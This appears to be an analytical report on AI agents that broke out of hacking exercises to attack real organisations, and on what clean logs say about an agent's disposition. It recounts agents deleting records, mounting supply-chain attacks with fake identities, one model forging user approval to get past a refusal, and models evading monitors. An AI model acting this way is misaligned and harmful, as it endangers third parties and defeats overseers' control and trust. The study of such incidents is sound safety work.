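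In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. It did this in four runs. An internal research model broke into outside parties' accounts after concluding that it was on a replica of the entire internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

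It is hard to tell how much the statement about a simulation contributed. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning regularly described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless about possible harm.

The best support for this change comes from reruns in which Anthropic restarted the models partway through their tasks and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results out of context were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the copy carrying out the attack.

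Opus 4.7 identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its targets as real, but that may have been luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 it had reviewed. That rate is a poor estimate of how often Claude attacks when it has the chance, because in many runs Claude may have had no working connection, or an exercise it could easily solve as intended. Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. These rates come from a situation designed to tempt the model,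 and the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this with the accidental access in Anthropic's own cases. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the test consisted of 122 runs by seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking filters switched off. The institute found 19 actions outside the permitted scope across ten runs, all between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

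In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target might use. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

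Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (about 3%). The nine runs were partly connected, because one agent left account details and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. As at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately helped one another.

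Some of the prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude it could not solve the exercise within the rules. These exercises resembled the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, and the institute thinks such tasks push models towards breaking rules. The error can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still went beyond it. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and the institute had not previously thought such an instruction necessary.

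The agent reasoned inconsistently about what was real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as concluding that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise.

In October the institute published a follow-up study of alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the attack with simulated responses, so that nothing the model did could reach a real person. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

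Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers stopped and asked it about the maintainer, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. Six of the seven models they compared showed a similar gap between their actions and their answers. When the researchers added a section to the summary with instructions not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples.

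An explicit prohibition reduced the attack rate from 100% to 12%, which is a large drop, but the remaining 12% is worrying. The prohibition was in the agent's own notes, and the same words might work better in an operator's instructions. Mythos 5 may also have sometimes recognised that the recreation was a simulation, as it had wrongly claimed the original was.

Newer models do not always attack less. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in the recreated incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2026 finding that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

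### Directed and undirected attacks compared

The undirected attacks can be compared with two directed campaigns: the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, and one by a low-skilled attacker in Addis Ababa, whose logs OALABS recovered.

| Case | Who set the goal | Who chose the target | Who supplied the tools | Who corrected errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
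| GTG-1002 | The spies | The spies | The spies built a framework around standard programs; agents wrote some attack code | Agents adapted their methods; the spies checked their findings | About four breaches among some 30 targets |
| OALABS operator | The attacker | The attacker | The attacker supplied coding agents, which wrote many of the attack tools | Apparently the agents, for the most part | Breaches at 14 or more companies |
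| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI set a hacking exercise; agents decided to investigate the scorer | The agents | OpenAI supplied the working environment; agents found credentials and wrote attack code | The agents, often by testing one another's findings | Control of some servers and access to private data |
| Anthropic's four incidents | The testers set a hacking exercise | The testers named a fictional target; agents attacked real ones | The testers supplied the working environment; Mythos 5 made its own malicious package | Each agent, working alone | Access to outside systems in all four, with records deleted in one |

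### Which human contributions the agents could do without

The agents chose their own victims. They targeted a security vendor, an open-source project and Hugging Face because each seemed to offer a way to complete an exercise. Their choices were often poor. Opus 4.7 picked a company because of its name, and the attack on Hugging Face revealed nothing useful about the scorer. An agent can cause serious harm even when it chooses an organisation for a bad reason, but a criminal who wants customer data from one particular company would still have to name it.

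The agents also kept working without anyone telling them to continue. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no messages from a person. At OpenAI, an agent that was running out of its computing budget passed its notes to another that had more left. People still contributed indirectly, by paying for long runs and by training models to keep trying.

The agents dealt with many technical problems themselves but were much worse at correcting mistaken ideas about their situation. At OpenAI, for example, one agent reproduced the method for reading Hugging Face's files before hundreds of others took it up. Over several days, though, the agents there failed to discover that nothing would check how they had obtained their flags. The research model at Anthropic tested whether its internet was real and reached the wrong answer. A human operator would have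 caught such mistakes easily. But these mistakes helped cause the attacks, so a company can't count on a confused agent being harmless.

The agents found credentials, opened accounts and wrote attack code, supplying some of the tools and access that an attacker would normally provide. But people had already given them computers, a way to run commands and scaffolding that kept them working for hours, and had left or opened a route to the internet. The incidents therefore don't show that an agent with two narrow tools could get everything else it would need for an attack.

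These incidents have not yet shown that an agent can make money from a theft without a person's help. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they had no reason to sell data or demand a ransom. Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number but got none.

These incidents may have been possible only because people had switched off the safeguards. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The filter that checks Claude Code's actions when it runs without asking for approval would have blocked two of them. METR did not test OpenAI's filters but thought they would probably have stopped many of the steps in the Hugging Face attack. Such filters limit what an agent can carry out but don't affect whether it would try.

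Nobody directing these agents had criminal intent. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute all wanted a harmless test result, but each agent had been told to hack something. An agent that is already attacking a practice server, and may have spent hours looking for weaknesses, has to change little to attack a real one. Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use because an agent that answers billing questions, for example, doesn't start with an instruction to hack. That reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic also acknowledges that its tests before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe, even in hacking exercises.

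## What the cases imply about agents that behave well

Suppose a company's billing agent holds a key to the customer database and has never misused it. The misuse cases support an argument about why:

1. Criminals and spies have directed agents that exploited real systems, sometimes starting from a single stolen credential.
2. The company's agent runs on a similar model and has similar tools and access.
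3. If it tried to abuse its access, it would therefore have some chance of success.
4. Inability alone therefore does not explain its good behaviour.

This conclusion has limits. The agent could still be unwilling to abuse its access or unaware that it could, and a safety filter might stop it if it tried. The argument fails for an agent with much narrower tools than an intruder has.

### A lower bound on ability

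A successful attack shows that an agent with the same model, scaffolding and access can do at least what the attack required. An agent that fails may still be capable of more than it did in that attempt.

A successful attack also does not show how often agents succeed. An agent that breached 14 organisations succeeded 70% of the time if it attacked 20, but 0.07% of the time if it attacked 20,000. Misuse cases therefore give a lower bound on what agents can do, but the success rate could be almost anything above zero.

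The bound applies to the agent and its operator together. Cisco Talos seems to overlook this when it makes the same inference in the opposite direction, from undirected agents to directed ones. It uses the Hugging Face break-in, which nobody had ordered, to predict what criminals will soon do, and concludes that the capabilities exist and "the only missing ingredient is malicious intent". But in Talos's own cases, novices with plenty of malicious intent got much poorer results than experts did, so operators must contribute more than intent. An agent without an operator may lose some ability along with the intent.

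Encouragement from operators may have only a small effect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which Mythos 5.1 had to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It reached an average of 11.8 out of 16 milestones when it worked without interruption, and 12.6 when software told it to keep trying each time it gave up early. The task was well defined, though, and the testers supplied both the flaw and the goal. The result may not apply to an agent deciding what to do with a database key, which would have neither.

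### Why the bound lags behind the newest models

Most misuse evidence comes from models weaker than the best ones a company can use. The intrusions in Anthropic's September 2026 report took place between December 2025 and August 2026 and involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not Fable or Mythos, its most capable ones.

The difference in ability can be large. Anthropic gave three models a set of known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to write working exploits, with some of the browser's defences removed:

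| Model | Working exploits in 250 trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 221 | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | 131 | 52.4% |

Anthropic released Opus 5 only after mid-July 2026, so operations before then must have used older models.

The lag may matter less for an agent that already has a valid database key, because it may not need an exploit at all. In another test, on open-source software, the same three models differed mainly in how far they could exploit the flaws they found. Mythos 5.1 got the top score on 17 targets, Mythos 5 on 13 and Opus 5 on four. All three were about equally good at finding flaws, with some success in 79% to 80% of trials.

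Safeguards cause part of the lag. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stronger filters and is the version Anthropic offers to the public. When the filters flag a request as hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic found that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. A criminal's use of Fable 5.1 would therefore mostly show what Opus 4.8 can do. As long as the filters work, misuse cases will show less than the underlying model can do.

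The same filters would hold back a company's own Fable agent if it started hacking. They may be less useful against an agent that copies customer records with a key it is allowed to hold, because each step can look like ordinary work.

The lag makes the bound conservative. If older models could get through victims' networks, inability is even less likely to explain why an agent running on a newer model behaves well. But evidence of good behaviour can also go out of date when a company upgrades to a newer model. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) based its safety argument mainly on evidence about Claude Opus 4. The company found that the argument also covered Opus 4.1, but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

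### How much a clean log is worth

If the billing agent could have abused its access, a log showing no abuse should count in the agent's favour. We can use probability theory to work out how much.

Suppose there are only two kinds of agent: well-disposed agents, which never exploit their access, and agents that are disposed to exploit it. For an agent that is disposed to exploit, a single opportunity involves three probabilities:

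- n is the chance that it notices the opportunity.
- t is the chance that it acts, once it has noticed.
- v is the chance that somebody sees the abuse, once it has acted.

The company sees abuse only if all three things happen, which has probability n × t × v. The chance of seeing nothing is therefore 1 − ntv. With a well-disposed agent the company is certain to see nothing, so a clean log favours the well-disposed agent by:

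likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − ntv)

Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the company starts at even odds, meaning a 50% chance that its agent is well-disposed. With invented values for the three probabilities, one clean opportunity changes its view as follows:

| If disposed to exploit, the agent would be | n | t | v | Likelihood ratio | Chance it is well-disposed | Chance of abuse at the next opportunity |
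|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely able | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.04 | 51% | 2% |
| Able | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.56 | 61% | 16% |
| Able and good at hiding | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.09 | 52% | 19% |
| Able but rarely aware | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 51% | 2% |

A clean log is almost no evidence about the disposition of an agent that could hardly have misbehaved. When t rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the same log becomes noticeably more reassuring, but the danger also grows. In the "able" row, there is still a 39% chance that the agent is disposed to exploit, and such an agent would notice and act 40% of the time, so the chance of abuse next time is about 16%. Learning that agents are capable should therefore make a company more confident in an agent that has behaved well, but also more worried about being wrong.

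Concealment can cancel most of the gain. If the agent's ability also lets it hide its actions, and v falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the ratio drops from 1.56 to 1.09. Even so, v would have to fall below 0.09 before the log was weaker evidence than one from a barely able agent.

Misuse evidence bears mainly on t. An agent that cannot work out what its key gives access to will seldom abuse it. The link is weak, though, because an incompetent agent might still try, and its failed attempts would appear in the log. Inability explains a clean log only if the agent is too weak even to make a visible attempt.

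The cases provide little evidence about n, the chance that an agent notices an opportunity for abuse, because a criminal had pointed out the opportunity. This matters because an agent that rarely notices such opportunities can look very safe. In the last row of the table, the chance of abuse at the next opportunity is only 2%, but it would rise to about 24% if a planted message drew the agent's attention to the key and so raised n to 1.

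The cases also provide little evidence about v. Every published operation was detected, so the cases cannot include an agent that hid successfully. The closest evidence comes from GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, whose agents kept modifying its malware until security products stopped detecting it. That shows some skill at evasion, but a company that records its own agent's tool calls can see much more than an antivirus program can.

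An agent may also behave well in one situation and badly in another, so dividing agents into two kinds is too simple. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that were blocked by a login screen, without supplying a password. In every run, every production Claude model it tested looked for a way in, for example by guessing passwords. Anthropic had found that some of its training tasks accidentally rewarded this behavior. A billing agent might work for months without encountering such a screen, and its clean log would not show what it would do if it did.

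### Agents told that the work was authorised

Many of the criminals lied to the model about what they were doing. Cisco Talos found that, on every model and platform it saw, a simple claim of permission was usually enough to get the model to comply. If a model refuses a task and then completes it when given a different reason for it, the model was able to do the task all along. At least some of the good behaviour of capable agents is therefore due to refusal rather than inability.

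The bulk mailer case in the Talos logs shows how little may have to change before a model stops objecting to a task. The model objected to a plan to email people who had never signed up, calling it "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed, without proof, that the addresses belonged to former users of their own website. This claim did not change what the model was able to do, but the model dropped its objection completely. The names of the address lists pointed to other companies, and the model even suggested an innocent explanation for them that the operator had not offered.

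Complying with a lie does not show that a model would do harm knowingly. The mailer's model was careless when it explained away the names of the lists, which should have made it doubt the story it was given. Such cases are fair evidence that a model is too easily persuaded, but poor evidence that it would attack a company it knew to be an unwilling victim.

A company's own agent can have this problem too, even if its owner has no reason to lie to it. An outsider could plant a false message in something the agent reads. The agent can also make the false claim itself, as Anthropic found when it monitored Fable 5.1 inside the company. In one case, a helper agent refused to post a code review because the user had not directly asked it to. Fable 5.1 then started another helper and gave it an instruction written as if it came from the user, but a filter blocked the attempt. In another case, a deletion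 needed the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation giving approval that the user had never written.

Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and in each case the agent was trying to finish the user's task. Still, refusal is a less reliable barrier if one agent can invent the permission that another is waiting for. Mythos 5.1 was also somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, although it ignored explicit limits less often than earlier models. A company would therefore probably do better to state clearly what its agent must not do than to rely on it to question claims of permission.

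### Restraint as real evidence

A single clean opportunity is weak evidence, but a working agent may have hundreds. If an agent that is disposed to exploit has k opportunities, and what happens at one does not affect the others, the ratio becomes:

1 / (1 − ntv)ᵏ

Even for the barely able agent in the table, 100 clean opportunities give a ratio of about 39. Starting from even odds, that raises the chance that the agent is well-disposed to more than 97%.

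On the most optimistic reading, few of today's agents are disposed to exploit their access. The misuse cases show that current models can do real damage, so incompetence alone doesn't explain why agents behave well. Companies use the same models for a huge amount of ordinary work, and serious abuse by the agents seems to be rare. If many of them were disposed to it, somebody should have seen much more of it by now.

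Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies on similar reasoning about catastrophic harm, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A model trying to cause such harm would probably have to make several attempts, many of them where Anthropic monitors its models, so the company would be likely to detect at least one and intervene. The argument depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If so, the post explains, Anthropic can treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. In terms of the formula, Anthropic is claiming that v is high.

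Decent evidence supports this claim. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Fable 5.1 found no openly malicious actions and no long-term deception. In an earlier assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, although previous versions had actively obscured their actions in rare cases. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 incidents in which agents overstepped their limits and deceived someone. The agents did not effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs in any of these incidents.

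Most of the outputs that Anthropic monitors probably come from tasks that offer little chance of abuse, so a rate below 0.01% of all outputs does not mean that Fable 5.1 avoids abuse in 99.99% of the cases where it is possible. Nobody has published the number of those cases, k.

### Agents that wait or hide

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and not be reassured, because a capable agent might behave well only until misbehaving is worthwhile. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Anthropic in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has a lot to gain. In ordinary billing work, t would then be close to zero. The log would stay clean for years, and nobody could tell from it what the agent would do with a better opportunity.

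Hiding also causes more trouble over a long record than the table suggests, because v = 0.2 can mean two very different things. It might mean that every abuse has a one-in-five chance of being visible. In that case 100 clean opportunities would give a ratio of about 4,200, which is overwhelming evidence in the agent's favour. Or it might mean that four in five of the agents disposed to exploit hide perfectly every time, while the fifth never hides. The ratio could then never rise above:

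1 / 0.8 = 1.25

A long record is therefore good protection against an agent that hides imperfectly, and almost none against one that always hides well.

Current models do not seem able to hide misbehaviour reliably. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 try to complete a hidden task while another model watched for suspicious behaviour. It succeeded without being caught in 22% of attempts when it worked without written reasoning, and in 13.9% when it reasoned in writing first. Mythos Preview had succeeded in 15% of attempts against a weaker monitor. Anthropic treats such results as weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor, but does not consider the model a significantly greater threat to its oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also fell well short of perfect concealment. METR found only small falsified passages, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

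Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now. He is less confident in the people monitoring the agents, and asks, "Are you sure you would notice?" Anthropic learned of the break-ins that occurred during its own tests only when it reviewed the records later, even though the agents had not hidden anything. Anthropic's system card acknowledges that the company's evaluations had missed the problem. METR's catalogue says routine monitoring could catch every incident it lists, with the caveat "if applied". A company that never reads its agent's logs has a low v even if the agent makes no effort to hide.

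Mowshowitz bases his argument on missed incidents and on models' awareness of being tested, rather than on criminal misuse. The misuse cases would add little support, because an agent that attacks on a criminal's instructions doesn't show whether it would otherwise have waited for its own chance to attack.

More direct evidence supports the optimistic reading of present agents, provided that somebody checks the logs. The sceptical reading will be harder to dismiss if models keep getting better at hidden tasks. A company can improve its own evidence by leaving a decoy key where the agent is sure to find it and watching what the agent does. This brings n and v close to 1, so with t at 0.5 a single clean result gives a ratio of about 2, and ten independent ones give about 1,000. But if the agent can recognise a decoy, t falls during the test and stays high elsewhere, so the results are much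 weaker evidence than those ratios would indicate.
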